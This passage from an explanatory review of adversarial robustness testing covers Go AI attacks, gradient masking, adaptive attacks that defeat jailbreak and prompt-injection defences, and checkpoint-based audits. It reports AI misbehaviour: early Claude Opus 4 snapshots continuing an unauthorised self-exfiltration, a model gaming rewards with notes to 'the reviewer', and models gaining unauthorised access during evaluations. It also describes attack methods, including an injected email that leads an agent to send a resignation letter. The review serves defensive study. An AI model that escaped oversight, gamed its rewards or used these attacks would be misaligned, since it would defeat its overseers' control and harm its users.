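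Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had started a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which the program trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved program. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer to find out whether KataGo's type of network caused the vulnerability.

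In each of the nine rounds, 18% of the program's training games were against a frozen copy of the attacker, and the rest were against itself. The program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that attacker, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. New attackers still won often, even when the program searched far beyond the 64 steps per move that make it superhuman:

| Defence | New attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
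|---|---|---|---|
| Training positions, December 2023 version | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |

The vision transformer also lost to cyclic attacks, so KataGo's type of network was not the cause of this weakness. The attacker from outside the series needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

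Each new attacker found a slightly different version of the ring. The program wasn't forgetting old attacks and relearning them, but it failed to apply what it had learned to the new versions, which a person would have found no harder to defend against. The nine rounds did make the program harder to beat when it searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training mostly against copies of itself gives the program too little variety to learn the general rule.

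Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on CoER, freezing the finished defender and continuing to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%, far below the win rates in Go. But it started from a checkpoint trained alongside the defender, while the Go attacker with the 81% win rate had taken no part in the nine rounds. CoER's attackers and defenders also share a base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models might find weaknesses theirs missed.

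## Why can a model pass the attacks used in its training and still be vulnerable?

The attacks used in training may be too weak to find harmful inputs that the threat model allows. They may also be strong but narrow, so the model learns to resist one kind of change and stays vulnerable to others. A better search can find failures a weak attack missed, but only among the changes it is allowed to make.

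### How a model can hide its gradients

Suppose an attacker changes an image along a single direction, and the loss rises steadily. In a two-class problem, the classifier's answer becomes wrong once the loss passes 0.69. The developer then adds a layer that makes the loss rise in jumps:

| Change per colour value (out of 255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
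| Smooth loss | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Stepped loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Both loss curves reach 1.8, so the new layer has not removed the harmful inputs. But the stepped curve is flat between its jumps, so if PGD starts at 1/255, it computes a gradient of zero and stays there, and the test counts the image as robust. An attacker who compares the loss at 1/255 with the loss at 5/255 finds a rise of 0.8 over a distance of 4/255, the same slope as on the smooth curve.

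This is gradient masking: the model still makes the errors, but its gradients no longer lead an attack to them. Training can cause it by accident, as in catastrophic overfitting. Defences can also have it built in, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called obfuscated gradients. They found three forms and a way around each:

| What the defence does | Problem for the attacker | Way around it |
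|---|---|---|
| Uses steps, rounding or unstable arithmetic | The gradient is missing or wrong | Compute the gradient through a smooth approximation of the awkward part |
| Changes the input or the network at random | Each gradient reflects one random draw | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Runs a long computation before classifying | The gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes | Search only among inputs that the computation leaves unchanged |

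Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its claimed robustness held up.

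One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how a weak attack can undermine adversarial training. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones and four zeros. Because the encoding changes in jumps, ordinary PGD has no gradient to follow. The defence's developers designed a special attack, trained the network on it and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues got the same 80% with that attack, but when they treated each jump as a gradual slope to compute gradients, robust accuracy fell to 30%. A network trained with PGD but without the encoding kept 47%.

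In the developers' own tests, adversarial examples made against a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than attacks with full access to the defended network caused. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

### Why adaptive attacks can also fail

An adaptive attack targets a particular defence and uses knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defences for image classifiers came with tests against such attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated all 13 defences they examined, at least in part. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. The developers of 12 of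 the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the 13th did not reply.

One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even when the input changed by less than 0.1%, so a gradient describes only the stretch where the attacker computes it.

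An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with k-winners-take-all activations had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps in the network's loss. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0.16%, much lower than adversarial training would have given without k-winners-take-all. The attack used in training had to climb the same jagged loss, and if it seldom finds harmful inputs, the network cannot learn to resist them.

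RobustBench lists a different network that uses k-winners-take-all, with 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This fell to 7.40% under a stronger test that combined one gradient attack with 30 restarts of Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Four other published defences on the list have robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, although their clean accuracies are between 89% and 94%. The list doesn't include the causes of these failures, so gradient masking is only one possibility.

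### Robustness to one kind of change

Training against a strong attack still covers only the changes that the attack's budget allows. The usual image budget limits each colour value separately, for example to a change of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 stays within that limit and moves the image by 1.74 in straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Changing just one value by 128/255 moves the image by only 0.50, but it breaks the limit, so PGD training never includes it. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel can also break the limit wherever light meets dark, although a person would barely notice.

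Athalye and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained only under the usual limit had limited robustness under other measures of distance. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists this failure to transfer between threat models as one of the main limitations of adversarial training. Some protection does carry over, though. Carlini and colleagues note that adversarially robust models tend to resist random noise better than ordinary ones.

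For defences meant to give general robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with rotations, shifts, noise and common image faults, and advise against training on them. A program can try many rotations and shifts without using gradients, so gradient masking cannot hide the failures. A network that fails these tests may still be as robust as its developer claimed against perturbations within the original limit.

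The same problem appears in text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages in a large collection; rerankers, which rank those passages; and reward models, which rate a language model's replies. Scores make failures easy to define. An attack that swaps tokens succeeds if it lifts an irrelevant passage to first place, and one that inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage succeeds if the score rises at all.

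Each training method in the table made a single change per example. The test attacks could make up to 512 edits, and failed attacks counted as 512 in the average. These are the results for the rerankers:

| Attacks used in training | Token swaps: success (average edits) | Unrelated sentence inserted | Search query inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% (62) | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Simple spelling and word edits | 95.2% (106) | 23.0% | 3.05% |
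| Token swaps chosen by gradient | 88.3% (178) | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Embedding changes (PGD) | 97.6% (76) | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Inserted text | 100% (52) | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| All four | 94.5% (151) | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training on token swaps nearly tripled the number of edits a token-swap attack needed, but gave almost no protection against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated failures on inserted text, but made token-swap attacks slightly easier. The two kinds of training taught models to resist different attacks, rather than making their weaknesses harder for a search to find.

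Robustness transferred better between attacks in reward models. Training on inserted text raised the average number of token swaps needed for a successful attack from 94 to 142. Combining all four training methods lowered the success rate of token swaps from 95.3% to 64.7% and of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%. Average performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9, and the reranker trained with all four methods did a little better than the original.

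Tamber and colleagues also tested the combined reward models against an attack not used in their training, by training a language model to earn high scores from them. In one comparison, a judge model preferred that language model's replies 46.3% of the time and the replies of one trained with an ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time. This suggests that the combined models were harder to exploit, but the difference is small and depends on another model's judgement.

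### Twelve defences for language models

An attack on a language model can be both weak and narrow. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that most developers test defences either with a fixed list of old attacks or with a general-purpose search that uses little computation and isn't adapted to the defence. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using methods suited to each.

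All four methods follow the same loop. The attacker proposes prompts, scores the results, selects the most promising and uses them to improve the next attempt. One method uses gradients to improve its prompts, another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and a third has a language model revise the best attacks so far. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

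| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | 100% |
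| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. A fixed set of attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because automatic judges can be fooled. The figures come from different benchmarks, so they do not show which defence is best.

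Many successful injections did not look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's goal as a routine step in the user's task, which also made them hard for filters to recognise. The prompts generated with reinforcement learning against the models trained on known attacks mostly imitated system-level instructions.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed or weak set of attacks does not generalise. In image classification, they add, only training with attacks optimised during the run has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used. Even that may not be enough for text. Data Sentinel's detector was trained with a min-max objective intended to resist adaptive attacks, and it still failed every time. Nasr and colleagues did not test the methods from the previous two sections, such as MixAT or MAGIC, so their results don't show how well those would perform.

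### Do real attackers have this much access and computation?

One objection to testing with adaptive attacks is that it assumes an unusually capable attacker. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, argues that these attacks give the attacker an extra capability and answer a different question. It limits its claims to injections written without access to the defended model. The survey by Mia and colleagues offers some support for this objection, finding that jailbreak methods commonly need many queries, a lot of computation or information about the target.

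Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in a day. Athalye and colleagues took the same position in their work on images. They do not consider a model more robust than another if it takes ten times as long to attack but fails just as often.

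The number of queries an attack takes matters to a developer deciding how to deploy a model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attacks on the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker could make 150 queries and 34% of the time at the largest budget. A limit on queries would therefore have prevented many of the failures.

But successful attackers do not always need special access or many attempts. In a smaller experiment from the same work, an attacker with 25 queries found injections that worked in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini Flash 3.6. It used the public service, with the provider's external defences running. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent got Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 to reveal all the secrets in their prompts within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet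 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all. Human participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition found attacks in every case, even with limited information and feedback.

The same evaluation of secrets also tested a defence in which ordinary program code checked each reply before the user received it, and none of 15,000 attacks leaked a secret. The filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated were mostly language models trained to recognise attacks. Recognising attacks is a much less precise task than blocking a known secret.

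A tester can also choose an attacker between these extremes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker a full description of the defence and up to ten rounds of queries, but no access to weights or gradients. Developers have full access to their own checkpoints, so they can also test with attacks that use weights and gradients.

### What a test during training needs

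The developer should test each checkpoint with a stronger attack than the one used in training, one that uses more steps, several starting points and a different loss. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on the training attack, even if it is the strongest one known, because training has tuned the model against it.

A stronger gradient attack can still fail on masked gradients, so the test also needs attacks that work without them. Comparing attacks with each other can then show whether the search is working. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues suggest these comparisons for images:

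| Comparison | Expected result | If it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps against one step | Many steps succeed more often | The search is getting stuck |
| Gradient attack against one without gradients | The gradient attack succeeds more often | The model may be masking its gradients |
| Gradient attack against thousands of random changes | Random changes find nothing new | The gradient attack needs improving |
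| Larger budget against smaller | Success does not fall | The attack has a flaw |
| Budget of half the colour range | Accuracy falls to guessing, because any image can become solid grey | The attack has a flaw |
| Twice as many steps | Success hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients from Athalye and colleagues do not cover every case, although researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test. Attacks generated on another model are also a limited check. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they cannot disprove a claim of, say, 40% robust accuracy.

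The developer should combine the results of several attacks for each input, as AutoAttack does. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 images, and 10 images are in both groups. The model's robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but it withstands both on only 50 images.

To detect narrow robustness, the developer needs held-out attacks of a different kind from those used in training. These could be rotations and shifts for an image classifier trained with PGD, or persuasive rewrites for a language model trained on token searches. R2D2 resisted persuasive rewrites far less well than it resisted GCG. Once the developer trains on a held-out attack, they can no longer use it to detect narrow robustness.

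The developer should measure how often attacks succeed at several levels of effort, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, and use the same levels for every checkpoint. If the success rate is still rising at the highest level, the test has not reached the limit of the model's vulnerability. Tamber and colleagues found that small attack budgets made their models look more robust than they were.

An attack success rate that stays at zero is hard to interpret, because the attack itself may be too weak. RAISED tried an adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defence none of the attack's attempts earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. RAISED rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness. Running the same attack on an undefended or deliberately weakened model would show whether it can succeed at all.

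A program can run all these checks at every checkpoint, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together 100%. People who know how the developer trained the model should therefore try to break it themselves before release.

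## Have tests during training caught language-model vulnerabilities before release?

Tests during training have caught some language-model vulnerabilities before release. In 2025 Anthropic found that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 obeyed dangerous instructions, and it largely fixed the problem before release. But most of the evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own work, and some failures they knew about remained at release. In the most direct experiment, academics used saved checkpoints to attack models whose training had already ended.

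### Carrying an attack from one checkpoint to the next

GCG, the attack that searches for tokens to add to a prompt, depends heavily on where its search starts. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues used checkpoints to find better starting points. They first published their results in May 2025 and have since revised them.

They studied defences that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. Before this fine-tuning the model is easy to attack, and it generally becomes harder to attack as training goes on. The audit follows the model along that path:

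1. Attack the model as it was before the defence, and keep the added tokens that work.
2. Use those tokens as the starting point for an attack on the next checkpoint.
3. Adjust them until they work again or the search stops making progress.
4. Repeat until the attack reaches the finished model.

Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so tokens that work on one usually need only small changes to work on the next. The search used most of its steps on checkpoints between the 10th and 50th updates, when training changed the weights most.

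The main test used 50 prompts, each with an injected instruction to print one fixed word. An attack succeeded if the model's reply began with that word. These are the results for SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to prefer answering the user over obeying the injection:

| Model with SecAlign | Standard GCG, 500 steps | Standard GCG, same number of steps as the audit | Checkpoint audit |
|---|---|---|---|
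| Llama-3 8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Extra steps barely helped the standard attack, so the audit's advantage came from its starting points. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 88% success rate is about 76% to 94%, far above the interval for the 12% rate. Other published improvements to GCG reached at most 16% on the Llama-3 model. The method also raised the success rate of BEAST, the attack that needs no gradients, from 0% to 80% on 20 prompts.

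SecAlign's developers reported attack success rates of 0% and 1% for standard GCG on the Llama-3 and Mistral models. Yang and colleagues found that the original code searched for attacks with one prompt format and tested them with another, which probably made the defence look stronger than it was.

Fine-tuning the Llama-3 model produced 898 checkpoints. Attacking all of them takes a lot of computation, so the team tried keeping only those where the training gradient was large. They tested this on 20 prompts:

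| Checkpoints attacked | Average steps per prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 898 | 4,228 | 100% |
| 102 | 3,077 | 100% |
| 64 | 2,033 | 100% |
| 29 | 1,475 | 90% |
| 12 | 1,213 | 45% |
| 5 | 798 | 20% |

Ten evenly spaced checkpoints gave 65%, so the audit can still find many failures when a developer has saved only a few. At about three seconds per step on an A100 GPU, an audit with 64 checkpoints takes an average of about 1.7 GPU-hours per prompt. That is about four times the 25-minute maximum for the standard 500-step attack, although Yang and colleagues describe the audit's compute as comparable to that of standard evaluations.

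### Could an outside attacker exploit the same weaknesses?

The team tested whether a vulnerability matters if only the developer can find it, since outsiders rarely have the developer's checkpoints. They searched for one set of tokens that worked on ten prompts at once. On 198 other prompts, these tokens succeeded 75.3% of the time against the SecAlign version of Llama-3, while the tokens found by standard GCG never worked.

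They then tried the same tokens on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model that combines Llama-3.1 with a newer version of the defence. The audit's tokens succeeded 63.9% of the time, and standard GCG's tokens again never worked. This attack needed no access to the target's weights or checkpoints. But tokens found on the Mistral and Qwen models succeeded 0% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, so the attack transferred only from a closely related model.

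An attacker who has both the undefended and the defended weights can also make substitute checkpoints by mixing them:

mixed weights = (1 − t) · undefended weights + t · defended weights

If a weight is 0.20 before the defence and 0.30 after it, the mixture a quarter of the way along has 0.225. With 51 such mixtures, the attack succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts. Keeping the checkpoints secret therefore gives little protection when the weights from before and after the defence are both public.

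The main results might not carry over to other injections, because printing a fixed word is a simple goal. On 20 prompts with different instructions and target words, the audit succeeded 80% of the time and standard GCG 15%. The gain was smaller for jailbreaks, where the success rate against a version of Llama-3 fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests rose from 56% to 68%. The jailbreak test counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer was useless.

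The audit examines a finished model, using checkpoints to help. Other researchers had already published both defences in the main experiment, so the audit did not prevent the release of a vulnerable model. But it exposed weaknesses that realistic attackers could also find. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat Meta-SecAlign and StruQ, the other defence in the audit.

### Training on the attacks the audit found

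Yang and colleagues also put the successful attacks back into training. They fine-tuned the SecAlign version of Llama-3 on 30 prompts to prefer the normal answer over the injected one. They then repeated the audit on 20 other prompts across all 35 new checkpoints, starting from the tokens that had defeated the old version.

| Attacks in the extra training | Success of the repeated audit |
|---|---|
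| No extra training | 100% |
| Injected instruction alone | 95% |
| Instruction with standard GCG tokens | 85% |
| Instruction with the audit's tokens | 50% |

The stronger attacks made better training data, though the gap between 85% and 50% is only seven of the 20 prompts. Every attack in training and testing used the same injected instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether the repair would cover other instructions. Even with the same instruction, half the attacks still worked. The result for that instruction alone suggests that the model did not simply learn to ignore it.

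### Does ordinary fine-tuning change robustness?

A checkpoint's test results may no longer hold after further training. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and attacked the model's embeddings every 50 steps. The attack succeeded 62.5% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Rate at step 500 |
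|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 61.25% | 71.25% | 65.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Engineering | 57.5% | 63.75% | 60.0% |
| Legal | 57.5% | 71.25% | 57.5% |
| Harmful requests and answers, first set | 65.0% | 73.75% | 70.0% |
| Harmful requests and answers, second set | 66.25% | 71.25% | 68.75% |

On the four ordinary datasets, the rate rose and fell without a consistent trend. The test had 80 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, and much of the movement may be chance. The legal model's final checkpoint had the lowest rate, but a developer who picked it for that reason might be relying on chance.

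After fine-tuning the models, Pandey and colleagues tested them with three attacks that search for adversarial text. The average success rate was 18.8% against the original model and between 20.0% and 21.7% against the models trained on ordinary data. They interpret this as increased vulnerability, especially for the legal and cybersecurity models, but the largest rise, 2.9 points, is only about two prompts per attack.

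Harmful data had a much larger effect. The second harmful dataset raised GCG's success rate from 13.8% to 56.3%, but the embedding attack's success rate at step 500 was only about six points above where it started. A developer who tested checkpoints only with the embedding attack would have missed most of that change. Xhonneux and colleagues had suggested measuring robustness with such attacks instead of GCG because they need less compute, and this result counts against relying on them alone. A test of general knowledge would not have revealed the change either, because the model's MMLU score fell only from 68.0% to 66.5%.

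### What early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 revealed

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 during fine-tuning and reported the results in May 2025. The most serious problem it reported was that early snapshots of the model often obeyed system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour. System prompts are the top-level instructions that a company building on the model supplies before a conversation begins. In a simulation where the system prompt described the model as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, the model ordered drugs and stolen identities and tried extensively to find nuclear material. In other tests it gave advice on terrorist attacks against infrastructure.

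While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but did not think the omission was the only cause. Fixing the problem took several rounds of training changes.

A narrower test used system prompts for apps that would deceive their users, such as a medical adviser meant to sell sham products. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final model complied much less often, returning to the rate of earlier Claude models. Anthropic gives no figures for this improvement.

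The released model still obeyed harmful system prompts on rare occasions, usually only when the attacker also wrote a long opening for the model's reply, called a prefill. The attacker generally had to repeat the prefill on every turn and often include specialist knowledge.

This is the clearest case in which a test during training led to a repair before release. A test of the finished model might have found the same failure, but the developer would have had less time to trace it to a missing dataset and try several fixes.

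Anthropic also found that an early checkpoint sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI because its pretraining data contained about 150,000 published transcripts from the company's research on such behaviour, without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. Further changes to training largely removed the persona.

Some tests used a prompt in which Claude Opus 4 had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers without permission, and the model generally continued the attempt. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this. Anthropic's specific fix also came too late, very near the end of training, so the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company did not consider it an immediate threat, because it trusted its security measures and because the model rarely started such attempts itself.

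Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot and found more strategic deception than in any model it had studied. It advised against deploying that snapshot, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's obedience to system prompts, which Anthropic had not yet fixed. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but judged from similar scenarios that it behaved roughly like Anthropic's other released models.

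The final version of Claude Opus 4 was also tested in about 600 prompt-injection scenarios, where it resisted 71% of attacks without safeguards and 89% with them. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted 74% and 88%, so the newer model was not clearly better. Opus 4 did do better against jailbreaks. In the standard mode, at least one jailbreak worked on 18.2% of requests, compared with 32.0% for Sonnet 3.7. The models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show how much the tests during training contributed.

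### Attacks on Gemini and the Atlas browser

Google DeepMind continuously runs automated prompt injections against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's main example, a user asks Gemini to summarise unread emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to forward private information to the attacker.

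The attacker does not know what private data the model will have or exactly what the user will ask. A good injection x therefore has to work across many conversations, and the attacker wants the one that gives

max over x of { average over (u, d) of success(u, d, x) }

Here u is the user's request and d is the private data. Success is 1 if the model calls the function that sends the data to the attacker, with the data in the right form, and 0 otherwise. The attacker has no access to real conversations, so the search uses made-up ones. If an injection works in 12 of 20 conversations, its failure rate is 0.4, which the search tries to reduce. The tester then measures the injection on conversations that the search did not use.

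Like Nasr and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that many defences that resisted a fixed set of attacks failed against slightly altered versions of those attacks. More capable models were sometimes easier to attack, perhaps because models that follow instructions better also follow injected instructions better.

Google used what it learned from attacking Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5, including by fine-tuning it on adversarial data. Shi and colleagues report that this fine-tuning can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, but they do not consider it a sufficient defence by itself. They tested the model without the additional safeguards in Google's products, so their attack success rates do not apply to those products.

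OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an attacker with reinforcement learning to test the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. The attacker proposes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection several times before choosing a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers, who never see the agent's full reasoning.

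This attacker found injections that made the agent carry out harmful tasks with tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that OpenAI's human red teamers had not found. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a malicious email in the user's inbox and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI trained a new checkpoint against the attacks that worked and gave it to all Atlas users. The company had started building defences long before Atlas launched, but this search targeted agents already in use. The fix therefore came after release, though possibly before outsiders discovered the same attacks. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot judge how much it helped.

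### Monitoring a run and going back to a checkpoint

A developer can also watch how a model behaves on its training tasks, which can reveal problems while there is still time to change the run. This differs from adversarial testing because nobody alters an input to make the model fail.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview began showing signs of reward hacking during reinforcement learning, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. It wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to earn more from a reward meant to encourage honesty.

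Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour and changed the training tasks. It could do this because it had noticed the problem early. It had detected a similar tendency in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training.

By spring 2026 the company was creating training environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its real thinking. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults, and reinstated them only after fixing the problems.

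The checks still missed some faults. Automated monitors did not detect every flawed environment, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### When did the repairs happen?

A developer can find a failure early and still repair it late, so it helps to look at both dates:

| Failure | What the developer tested or monitored | When the repair came |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 obeys harmful system prompts | Snapshots during fine-tuning | Before release |
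| Claude Opus 4 continues an unauthorised escape | The model before training ended | Very late in training, with little effect |
| Mythos Preview games its rewards | The model during reinforcement learning | During the same run |
| Gemini 2.0 follows injected instructions | Gemini 2.0 | During training of Gemini 2.5 |
| Atlas follows injected instructions | The agent in use | After release |

Companies' own safety policies usually call for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A company could follow such a policy by measuring only dangerous capabilities, without trying new jailbreaks or prompt injections on each checkpoint.

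OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Its process for assessing and reducing risk applies to covered models that OpenAI has released. It also applies to some models used only inside the company, when the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

### Failures first seen in use or during a test

Some failures became public only after release. Fortune (2025) reported that users were sharing working prompt injections against OpenAI's Atlas soon after its launch. In one demonstration, buttons on a web page could make the agent replace the user's clipboard with a malicious link. OpenAI's earlier tests may have missed this weakness, or the company may have known about it and launched anyway.

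A model can also cause harm before its release. An unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal hacking tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The tests revealed this dangerous behaviour before public release but did not contain it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was tightening its isolation, network access and permissions.

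On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They happened during hacking evaluations, where an outside evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of training and internal use that spring, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

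Anthropic had already described the two main behaviours behind these incidents in earlier system cards. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to fit what it already believes, and the other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Tests had therefore found these tendencies, but neither training nor containment had dealt with them well enough.

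After the incidents, the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also built a monitor that stops a model when it tries to break out of a test. Outside evaluators now have to check each test environment by asking the model to escape from it, under close supervision and without internet access.

### Would the released models have been worse without the tests?

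None of these developers reports a controlled comparison. In a good one, a developer would train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint with the same amount of computation. Only one copy's training team would receive the results of attacks on its checkpoints. The developer would then test both finished models with held-out attacks. Comparing one released model with the next is no substitute, because their data, size and training methods also differ.

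Anthropic came closest to such a comparison for reward hacking. It trained a large model on 80 environments that it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The model before this training and several of the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can cause dangerous behaviour, which is a good reason to look for them during training. But it used only environments that models could exploit, while the company had flagged just over 10% of its normal mix for faults of any kind. So we can't tell from the experiment how much harm the company's checks prevented in its released models.

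The nearest equivalent for prompt injections is Yang and colleagues' retraining experiment, which varied only the attacks in the extra training data. The results support using a strong audit to find those attacks, but the experiment covered one model, one injected instruction and 20 test prompts.

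## What happens to a test once its findings are used for training?

When a developer trains a model on the failures a test has found, the model's score on that test usually improves, whether the training removed the weakness or only taught the model to handle the known cases. Suppose a tester finds 50 prompts that make a model reveal private data, and the developer trains the model to refuse all 50. The attack success rate on those prompts falls from 100% to zero. On 50 new prompts of the same kind, the rate might be 2% or 90%, and the developer can't tell which from the results on the old prompts.

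The problem is smaller for image classifiers, because a tester can run PGD again on new images within the same perturbation budget. Jailbreaks and harmful situations have no such limit, so any collection of them is a sample from a much larger set. Once the developer trains on that sample, it is no longer a fair measure of how well the model handles the rest.

### Training on scenarios like the test

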